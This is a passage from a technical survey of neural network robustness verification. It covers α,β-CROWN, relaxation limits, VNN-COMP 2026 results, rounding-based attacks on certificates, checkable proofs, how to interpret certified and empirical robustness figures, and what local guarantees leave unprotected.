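The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with an improved version of CROWN's linear bounds. One improvement, the α part, adjusts the lower line for each unstable neuron. CROWN sets this line's slope to 0 or 1, but every slope in between is also valid, so the verifier can search for the best one with gradient steps and still have a sound bound whenever it stops.

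The β part uses the condition that a split adds. In the case x1 ≤ x2 above, the bound of 0.2 came from the point (0.3, 0.2), which violates that condition. Since x1 − x2 is never positive in this case, adding β(x1 − x2) to the margin, with β ≥ 0, cannot raise it, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. With β = 1 the sum is 2·x1 − 0.3, which is at least 0.3, the true minimum for this case.

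According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the verifier can process tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor. That helps only up to a point, because 30 successive splits can produce about a billion regions.

MathWorks' tutorial *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* shows the possible outcomes of verification on a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. In its example, another aircraft is 15,000 feet away, directly to the left, and the network advises a weak right turn. CROWN proves that this advice never changes when there is 3% uncertainty in both aircraft's speeds. At 8%, CROWN's bounds are too loose for a proof, but optimising the slopes tightens them enough. At 25%, an attack finds speeds at which the network advises no action. That change may well be correct, since a much slower aircraft may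 pose no threat.

### A limit on layer-by-layer relaxations

Since splitting takes a lot of computation, researchers have looked for bounds that are tight enough without it. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) put the existing verifiers based on linear programming into one framework. It follows the usual approach of replacing each layer's activations with a convex set that contains them. They then computed the best bound the framework allows, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. For networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10, even the best bounds closed little of the gap between what PGD could break and what faster verifiers could prove.

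The small network has the same problem. CROWN's upper line touches the ReLU at both ends of its input range, z = −0.3 and z = 0.5, so no straight line in z that lies below it can still bound the ReLU from above. The bound of −0.05 is therefore the best this relaxation can give.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit with a tighter relaxation of each neuron, which uses the neuron's separate inputs instead of only their weighted sum. In the small network, this allows the inequality

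ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ x1 − 0.25·x2 − 0.15.

The inequality holds at all four corners of the square, and therefore everywhere inside, because its left side is convex. Substituting it gives a margin of at least 1.25·x2 − 0.15, which is at least 0.1. This proves stability without a split. On larger networks, the tighter relaxation verified substantially more cases than earlier relaxations, but it is not exact in general.

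Other relaxations account for how neurons vary together. A verifier can write each ReLU input z as p − n, where p and n are non-negative and p·n = 0, so that p is the ReLU's output. It can then collect the pairwise products of these variables in a matrix and relax the requirement that the entries be true products. A semidefinite relaxation requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues. The doubly non-negative relaxation, which Brown and colleagues studied in 2022, also requires every entry to be non-negative, as products of non-negative numbers must be.

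Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, solve this relaxation faster by writing the matrix as a two-column matrix times its transpose, which greatly reduces the number of unknowns. The new problem can have false minima, which can overstate the smallest margin, so they add a test that confirms when a solution is the true minimum of the relaxation.

The method matched the exact answer in 95% of cases on small networks with random weights, while ordinary semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew. But these networks had only two inputs and were not trained. The confirmation test is also a semidefinite program as large as the original one, so the method does not yet reduce the computation needed to produce complete proofs for image classifiers.

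### The 2026 verification competition

The best public comparison of verifiers is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, which the organisers ran on cloud machines of equal cost. Each case has a network, a property to verify and a time limit. Many of the properties are local stability, while others concern, for example, controller safety.

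A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout and loses 150 points for a wrong result. One wrong result cancels the points from 15 correct ones, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. On each benchmark, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool scores 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 cases.

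| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Penalised results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
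| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

A team at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including linear bounds, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

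The count of penalised results includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer, for example, blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The penalties are also less severe than their number suggests, because the score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero. NeuralSAT finished fourth despite 94 penalised results, 86 of them on a single benchmark.

A tool with no detected false proofs may still be unsound, because the organisers usually detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox only samples and optimises over inputs, and its developer describes its claims of safety as unsound, yet the organisers counted 204 of them as correct. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases and α,β-CROWN for 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known adversarial examples,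 and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT's proofs may all be valid, but its score is not enough to establish that.

The next table shows how network size relates to the number of cases solved.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 |
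| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| VGGNet-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its 18 properties allow only a single pixel to change. Attention layers are hard to bound, even in the tiny transformers. The percentages solved are not certified accuracies, because the transformer and residual-network benchmarks exclude cases that simple bounds could already prove.

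### Certified networks that still time out

Certified training makes proofs easier, but some still take a long time. Kaulen contributed a benchmark of six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted sum of an attack loss and an IBP loss. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases (about 5%).

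The timeouts were concentrated in the CIFAR-10 networks for radius 2/255. The standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% and timed out on 6.58% of images, while a wider one had 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. The share of images on which the network is both correct and stable could therefore be as high as 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wider one. Because of these timeouts, the verifier could not determine which network is more robust.

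For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 cases, of which 18 had previously timed out. The time limit averaged six minutes per case. α,β-CROWN solved 38 cases, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11. Vibecheck solved 33, and no other tool solved more than 20.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 16,777,217 exactly. If it does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. Ordinary rounding errors are far too small to invalidate a proof with a margin of 0.1, as in the small network, but they may invalidate one with a margin of one ten-millionth.

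Jia and Rinard exploited this against MIPVerify. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove it stable, took the worst permitted perturbation, and added random changes of about 0.0000002 per pixel. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five common ways of computing a convolution. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example inside a ball that the verifier had declared safe. This shows that an attacker who controls the input can sometimes defeat a certificate, but not how often ordinary certificates fail, because the test used borderline images.

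CROWN could not prove stability for any of the darkened digit images, so its looser bounds protected it from this attack. When Jia and Rinard also chose the network's weights, they could make CROWN give false proofs too. Certifying a slightly larger radius than necessary reduces the risk, but they stress that it does not guarantee a correct proof. A sounder approach is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

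A verifier that handles rounding carefully may still give a wrong guarantee for the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that such a verifier bounds the network's output in exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network's output depends on the hardware, the precision and the order of additions. They built networks that detect these features and change their behaviour in a chosen environment, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed versions correctly. The attack requires a malicious supplier, which is a realistic concern for anyone who uses a certificate to decide whether to accept an outside model.

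*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) closes part of this gap for Lipschitz certificates. It bounds the difference between the computed and exact scores at every input in the ball, then subtracts this bound from the margin. In the small network, the margin is 0.5 and a perturbation of l2 length 0.2 can lower it by at most 0.4, which leaves at least 0.1. The certificate therefore holds if rounding shifts the margin by less than 0.05 at each input.

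Developers can also restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that every machine computes the same result. But exact verification then becomes harder in theory. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) notes that verifying such quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the property concerns individual bits, and PSPACE contains all of NP.

The competition's organisers changed their rules in 2026 to deal with rounding. Earlier editions allowed counterexamples to violate the stated limits slightly, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. Now a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the limits, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample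 does not count against another tool's proof. This makes the scoring reproducible, although a borderline case could still come out differently on another machine.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier is a large program optimised for speed, so it may contain errors. If it reports an adversarial example, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that example. A claim of stability is harder to check, so some verifiers also output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

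*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes the usual format, a tree that records every split, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The multipliers combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. For the small network, the proof has two branches:

- For x1 ≥ x2, an error would require 2·x2 − 0.3 ≤ 0. Adding twice the constraint x2 ≥ 0.2 gives 0.1 ≤ 0, which is false.
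- For x1 ≤ x2, an error would require x1 + x2 − 0.3 ≤ 0. Adding x1 ≥ 0.3 and x2 ≥ 0.2 gives 0.2 ≤ 0, which is also false.

Checking the proof takes only arithmetic and does not require knowing how the verifier chose the split or the multipliers. The difficulty with large networks is that the proof's length can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that a method for producing short proofs of stability in every case would settle a major open problem by showing that NP = coNP.

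*TorchLean* (2026) applies the same principle in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It treats fast outside verifiers as untrusted and checks the bounds they export, so users only need to trust a small checker. This protects against errors in the verifier, but a proof about real numbers does not cover rounding in the deployed network. VNN-COMP's organisers hope to eventually require such proofs, which would address the problem of unsound tools scoring well.

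All these checks require access to the network's weights, which a company may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Das, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Azkaban*, present what they believe is the first zero-knowledge system for certifying robustness. A customer could use it to check a certificate without seeing the model.

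Cryptographic proofs use arithmetic that loses more precision than ordinary floating-point calculation, and Das and colleagues found that earlier protocols for certifying networks did not account for the resulting errors. Azkaban avoids false certificates by rounding its intervals safely at each step. But it relies on interval analysis, which is much less precise than branch and bound. A customer who could not see the weights would therefore get no certificate for the small network at radius 0.2, even though the network is stable there.

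## Reading and comparing reported robustness figures

A developer wants to know a model's true worst-case accuracy, the share of inputs on which it is both correct and stable. Papers on robustness instead report certified accuracy, which comes from proofs, and empirical robust accuracy, which comes from attacks. On a given test set, the true worst-case accuracy lies between these two figures.

### How to read the gap

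The gap between the two figures depends on the attack and the verifier as well as the network. Kaulen and colleagues retrained several CIFAR-10 networks with published settings, attacked them, and certified them with CROWN, which is fast but does not split a problem into cases. The table shows three of these networks at radius 2/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (CROWN) | Accuracy under attack |
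|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% |

The IBP network has the highest certified accuracy, but these figures don't show whether it is more robust than the MTL-IBP network. The IBP network's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy of 53.21% and its accuracy under attack of 57.50%, while the MTL-IBP network's lies between 50.09% and 68.76%. A slower verifier shows that MTL-IBP is better, because De Palma and colleagues used one to certify 63.24% for their own network with the same MTL-IBP settings, which is above the IBP network's upper limit of 57.50%. Test results prove that one model is more robust than another only if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack on the same images.

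A developer can check whether a weak attack or a weak verifier is causing a wide gap by strengthening both and seeing which figure changes. For adversarially trained networks, such as De Palma's teachers, the main cause is probably the verifier.

Time limits also differ. Kaulen and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image. VNN-COMP, the verification competition, caps the total at six hours per benchmark. Ladner and colleagues give the example of 100 cases at 3.6 minutes each. The same network could have a lower certified accuracy under the shorter limit.

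Both figures are measured on the test images, and accuracy on new images from the same source may differ. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much a sample average is likely to differ from the true average. With 95% confidence, a figure measured on 10,000 test images is within 1.4 percentage points of the true average. The margin is 6.1 points for 500 images and 13.6 for 100.

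### Four approaches compared

The next table compares the main ways to obtain a robust model. Its last column covers only results cited in this and earlier sections.

| Approach | Guarantee | Usual norm | Training cost | Cost per certificate | Largest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None, only resistance to the attacks tried | l-infinity or l2 | About 9 times ordinary training with a ten-step attack | Verifiers usually fail | ImageNet |
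| Bound-based training | Proof for the network | l-infinity | About twice ordinary training for IBP, more if the method adds an attack | About two predictions with IBP, or 7 to 52 seconds on average with α,β-CROWN (CIFAR-10, 2/255) | TinyImageNet |
| Lipschitz networks | Proof for the network | l2 | Little extra per update with spectral normalisation, more with orthogonal layers | One prediction and one division | ImageNet |
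| Randomised smoothing | Proof for the majority vote, with an error probability of usually 0.1% | l2 | Close to ordinary training with added noise, none with an existing denoiser and classifier | 10,000 to 100,000 predictions | ImageNet, usually 1% of the test images |

Adversarial training suits a developer who wants a large model to resist known attacks and does not need a proof of robustness. Bound-based training suits small networks whose input values can all change slightly at once, as when a sensor rounds every pixel. If the developer needs proofs only for a fixed set of inputs before release, the slow verifier is practical.

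A system that needs a certificate with every prediction has fewer options. Mangal and colleagues recommend Lipschitz networks for this because the developer computes the Lipschitz constant in advance. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, also call them the most practical method with guarantees. Plain IBP is fast enough too, but it lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Smoothing is the best choice for an existing large classifier if users can wait for thousands of predictions per input and accept a small chance of a false certificate.

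Certified accuracies measured in different norms cannot be used to rank approaches. On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt network reached 81.7% at an l2 radius of 36/255, and AD-CERT reached 35.8% at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. An l2 change of 36/255 spread evenly over the whole image alters each colour value of each pixel by only 0.65/255, so the two percentages measure resistance to different attacks.

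### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Robust models in every earlier table have lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary models. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where this loss is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise.
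- Each of d weak features follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, shifting all the weak features against the label moves their average to −0.03y, and the same classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

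No classifier for this task can be both highly accurate on ordinary inputs and robust to the attack. In 5 of every 100 ordinary inputs, the strong feature is wrong and contradicts the weak ones. A classifier with 99% accuracy can follow the strong feature in at most one of those five. After the attack, the two kinds of feature conflict in 95 of every 100 inputs, and the strong one is right. These inputs look just like the ordinary conflicting ones, so the classifier still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. Tsipras and colleagues prove the general limit, pδ/(1 − p), where p is the reliability of the strong feature and δ is the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs. More training data cannot raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

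Mangal and colleagues object that the classes in this task overlap, so the same input can have either label. Requiring stability makes sense only if the true label is stable too. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real image classes overlap by measuring the l-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest one of another class. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212. A classifier can be both correct and stable if this distance is at least twice the perturbation radius, or 0.062 at the usual radius of 0.031. Handwritten digits and a subset of ImageNet were also well separated, as were photographs of house numbers, once the researchers removed a few duplicate or very noisy images.

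They then proved that when classes are separated, a classifier that is both accurate and stable always exists. Their classifier assigns each input to the nearest class, much like the one in Leino and colleagues' argument for global Lipschitz constants.

Distances between existing images do not fully show whether a perturbation can change what an image depicts. An image can be far from every other image in the dataset and still be close to a possible image with another label. Bartoldson and colleagues inspected attacked CIFAR-10 images and found that a perturbation of about this size can produce a clear picture of something else.

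The proof also assumes that the classifier knows where each class lies, but a network has to learn this from examples. Separation does not explain why robustness carries over so poorly to new images. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gap for a TRADES network from 42.7 to 26.5 points, but raised its accuracy on attacked test images only from 48.6% to 52.3%.

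Prach and Lampert offer an explanation using a constructed dataset in which all but one of the input's coordinates are +1 or −1 at random, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last coordinate is a tiny copy of the label. A classifier that reads it has perfect accuracy, but a tiny perturbation erases it. A stable classifier must instead learn the arbitrary function, which requires seeing nearly every combination of the random coordinates. If the input has 27 coordinates, the 26 random ones have 67 million combinations, so a classifier trained on a million examples has to guess on more than 98% of them. The classes are well separated and a perfect robust classifier exists, but no algorithm can learn one from a million examples.

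CIFAR-10 has a milder form of this problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the total variance, and an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. A robust network can't use such faint differences. They also found that doubling the training data added about five points of certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255. Their Lipschitz networks could fit the training images robustly, so lack of capacity was not the obstacle.

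Other theoretical results fit this picture, although at first some seem to contradict it:

- *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This compares the hardest data distributions for each kind of learning. One particular task can still be easy to learn and hard to learn robustly.
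- Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary. They prove that training at radius ε moves the boundary from its most accurate position by at most a constant times √ε, or times ε if that boundary is smooth enough.
- *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds a conflict that persists with unlimited data, but its classes follow overlapping bell curves, much like the weak features above.

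For image benchmarks, the evidence suggests that robust training lowers accuracy more because data is scarce than because robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. Developers limited to today's datasets still lose accuracy when they train for robustness.

### Comparing whole trade-offs instead of single results

Certified training has settings, such as the weight on the IBP loss, that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Papers usually report one setting per method, so a new method can look better because its developers tuned it more carefully or chose a different balance. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared methods by their Pareto fronts. A result is on the front if no other result is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A network with 80% clean and 64% certified accuracy and another with 82% and 63% can both be on the front, but a third with 79% and 63%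 cannot, because the first is better on both measures.

An automated search ran three times for each method and benchmark, with 100 trials per run, or 300 in total. The search varied general settings, such as the learning rate and the length of the ramp-up, and each method's own trade-off parameter. It used fast verifiers to estimate certified accuracy, and α,β-CROWN then checked a selection of the best configurations. The table gives clean and certified accuracy in percent, first from earlier papers on each method and then after the search.

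| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 → 71.40 / 55.54 | 48.94 / 34.97 → 52.59 / 35.09 | 25.92 / 17.87 → 34.24 / 20.79 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 → 76.78 / 59.86 | 46.29 / 33.38 → 55.11 / 33.77 | 25.62 / 17.93 → 32.38 / 20.71 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 → 81.96 / 64.11 | 52.38 / 35.13 → 54.93 / 34.96 | 28.85 / 20.46 → 40.61 / 28.86 |
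| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 → 79.95 / 63.99 | 53.35 / 35.44 → 55.29 / 34.49 | 37.56 / 26.09 → 39.80 / 30.45 |

The older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, were badly under-tuned, partly because later papers had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified loss. The search found this shift to be crucial. SABR and MTL-IBP are still ahead at the two smaller radii. SABR tends to give higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP higher certified accuracy.

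Certified accuracy at 8/255 has improved little. The search's best configurations for certified accuracy reached 35.35% with IBP, which dates from 2018, and 35.27% with the newer MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy was about three points higher.

Retuning an existing method can matter more than introducing a new one. Another MTL-IBP configuration from the search reached 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, compared with 40.06% and 28.19% for AD-CERT, the distillation method from 2026. These figures undercut AD-CERT's claim to the best result, but they don't show that distillation is useless, since AD-CERT might also improve with the same search.

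The retuned figures are too high because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of tuning on the test set, which selects settings that happen to suit those images. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held back for tuning. The resulting fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

The researchers conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance, but part of the drop may come from training on fewer images. If Prach and Lampert's gain of five points per doubling of the training data applied here, losing a fifth of the data would lower the result by about 1.6 points, unless the researchers retrained the final networks on the full set.

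Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 cut SABR's total verification time from 1,585 to 227 hours and MTL-IBP's from 1,311 to 208. The fronts stayed the same according to the main text, but according to the more cautious appendix, the shorter limit recovered most of the configurations on them. A short limit is therefore good enough for choosing settings, but the final figure is better with a long one because certified accuracies still rose somewhat as the limit increased.

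### How much the random seed matters

Two networks trained with the same settings can still differ, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the data. Le and Cao trained ten digit-recognition networks that differed only in the random seed, stopping each once it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, with a limit of five minutes per image. At an l-infinity radius of 0.007, certified accuracy averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, while clean accuracy varied by only 0.057 points.

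Le and Cao compared this spread with the largest gain reported in each of 11 papers on certified robustness. Those gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao concluded that such gains are likely unconvincing.

The spread is real and can't be explained by a lucky choice of images. When the 100 images were split into halves, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of 98.6%. But three features of the experiment make it a poor guide to the published gains.

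First, the networks had ordinary training, whereas the 11 papers train or build models for certification. IBP-trained networks reach about 94% certified accuracy on digits at a radius of 0.3, more than 40 times the radius for the ordinarily trained networks.

Second, certified accuracy is unusually sensitive to the radius around 0.007. The average fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A difference of only about 0.001 in the networks' typical stable radii could alone produce a spread of nearly 30 points. On a second dataset, images of frost on Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

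Third, the results combine images where the verifier found an adversarial example with those where it ran out of time. Some of the spread may reflect how hard each network was to verify rather than how stable it was.

Kaulen and colleagues' results are more relevant, because they retrained networks made for certification, using three seeds for each. The largest standard deviation was about 0.5 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain even the smallest gain on Le and Cao's list. But three seeds give only a rough estimate, and many of the leads in earlier sections are below one point. Le and Cao's advice to report confidence intervals is sound, even though their figure of 28.9 points does not apply to certified models.

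### A checklist for a claimed result

- Which norm and radius does the figure use, and on what pixel scale? A radius of 2 on a scale from 0 to 255 is about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Is it an attack result or a certificate? For an attack, look for AutoAttack and an attack designed for that defence. For a certificate, check its error probability and whether it covers rounding.
- Does the certificate cover the deployed model? A proof for the full-precision network may not cover a compressed copy.
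- How many images did the researchers test, and did they count errors and timeouts as failures? Leaving out misclassified images raises the percentage.
- What is the clean accuracy?
- Did the competing methods get the same network size, training data, tuning effort, verifier and time limit?
- Did the researchers tune on separate validation images?
- How many seeds did they train, and is the gain clearly larger than the spread between them?
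- How long does one certificate take on the hardware that the system will use?

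## What a local guarantee leaves unprotected

A deployed model can be unsafe even if its robustness result passes every item on that checklist. A certificate covers one input, one perturbation set and one component of a larger system. To conclude that the model is safe in use, a developer must also know that its answers are correct, that the correct answer stays the same throughout the perturbation set, that future inputs resemble the test inputs, and that attackers stay inside the perturbation set.

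### A certified answer can be wrong

Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate can belong to a correct or an incorrect class, so it doesn't show whether someone has attacked the input. Their example is a random classifier that ignores its input and picks the same class with probability 0.75. Under randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5, every input gets a certified radius of 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.34. On a test set with ten equally common classes, this classifier is right 10% of the time.

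A certificate can hold for a wrong prediction. Benchmarks don't count these cases towards certified accuracy, which includes only correctly classified images, but after deployment nobody knows the correct label. Suppose an attacker moves the small network's input from (0.5, 0.4), where class A is correct, to (0.5, 0), where A is still correct. The margin is now 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.3, so the network returns B. The decision boundary is 0.15 away, so the wrong prediction B has a valid l2 certificate for every radius below 0.15.

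Mangal and colleagues consider a model that certifies each prediction at radius ε and abstains when it can't. They prove that if an attacker can move an input by at most ε, no input that receives an answer is an adversarial example. The original input must lie within ε of the one the model received, so it is inside the certified ball and has the same predicted class. In the small network, an attacker limited to 0.1 could reach (0.5, 0) only from inputs that the network already classifies as B. The example is consistent with this result because its attacker moved the input by 0.4, which exceeds that limit.

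The two theorems are compatible. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker's limit is within the certified radius. But the certificate shows only that the attacker did not change the prediction, which may already have been wrong for the original input.

An attacker who is not limited to small changes can aim for a certificate as well as an error. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack that makes large changes people hardly notice and moves the image far from any class boundary, so the certified network gives a wrong label with a high-confidence certificate. Adversarial examples often lie close to a boundary and so tend to have small certificates, but Cullen and colleagues point out that no theory supports using this as a test for tampering. They consider a missing certificate the only reliable information for an operator. Even this is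 ambiguous, since loose bounds can also cause it. Mangal and colleagues note that attackers can also trigger rejections on purpose to make a system less useful.

### What a test-set figure supports

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 test images are both correctly classified and certified at radius ε. By the sampling bound in the previous section, the share for new images from the same source is at least 58.6%, with 95% confidence. Mangal and colleagues prove that a model's accuracy on images attacked within ε can't fall below this share. An attacker can't change the answer on an image that the model classifies correctly and certifies, and they count every other image as an error.

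That theorem assumes that the true label is constant within each ball and that the unperturbed images come from the same distribution as the test images. It applies to an average over randomly drawn images and doesn't certify any particular future image.

An attacker who can choose the starting image doesn't have to perturb anything. They can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls the test set attack. This takes 20 attempts on average against a model with 95% clean accuracy, but five against a model with 80%. Defences that lower clean accuracy therefore make this attack easier.

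The source of the images can also change. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models, most of them trained against norm-bounded attacks. They ran the same kind of attack on images that differed from the training data, such as photographs with added fog or blur and newly collected test sets. Empirical robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for l-infinity models on CIFAR-10 and 27 points on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model dropped from 70.7% to 44.4%.

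Some models did far worse than average. One adversarially trained model lost 46 points on images with Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of nine.

For most of these changes, robustness on the original images predicted robustness on the new ones well. From this trend, Li and colleagues estimated that a model with perfect robust accuracy on the original images would achieve 66% on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. This is a long extrapolation from models that are far from perfect, but it suggests that better benchmark results alone will not close the gap.

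Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) report more optimistic results in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They found that both empirical and certified robustness carried over to a kind of image the models had not been trained on, and that adversarial augmentation helped considerably in a medical application. Their models learned from several kinds of images, whereas Li and colleagues' models learned from one. Robustness can also partly carry over and still fall by 20 points. Either way, a certificate computed on a new image remains valid, but results on the old test set may not predict how many new images will receive one.

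Neighbouring video frames usually differ only slightly, so they are a natural test of stability. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that most robustness methods then in use did not make models more reliable on these frames.

### Attackers who leave the ball

In a norm-bounded threat model, the attacker receives a random input and can make only a small change to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers design images from scratch, and someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

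Mądry and colleagues' digit network had held up well against l-infinity attacks of radius 0.3, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the attack could change background pixels by any amount as long as the digit stayed readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the network, typically caused an error within six attempts.

Li and colleagues measured the same weakness across many CIFAR-10 models, using six attacks that were new to most of them. Two are norm-bounded, one with an l-infinity radius of 12/255 and one with an l2 radius of 0.5. Of the remaining four, one shifts colours, one bends the image slightly, and two limit the change by a perceptual distance, which compares how a neural network represents the original and altered images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

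| Training | Clean images | l-infinity attack, 8/255 | Two new norm-bounded attacks | Four other new attacks | Shifted images, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 83.4 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 19.1 | 64.6 |
| Perceptual attack | 71.6 | 28.6 | 33.1 | 48.4 | 57.1 |
| Perceptual attack with a penalty meant for unseen attacks | 72.5 | 29.4 | 33.6 | 55.0 | 56.8 |
| CARD-Deck, designed for corrupted images | 96.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 |

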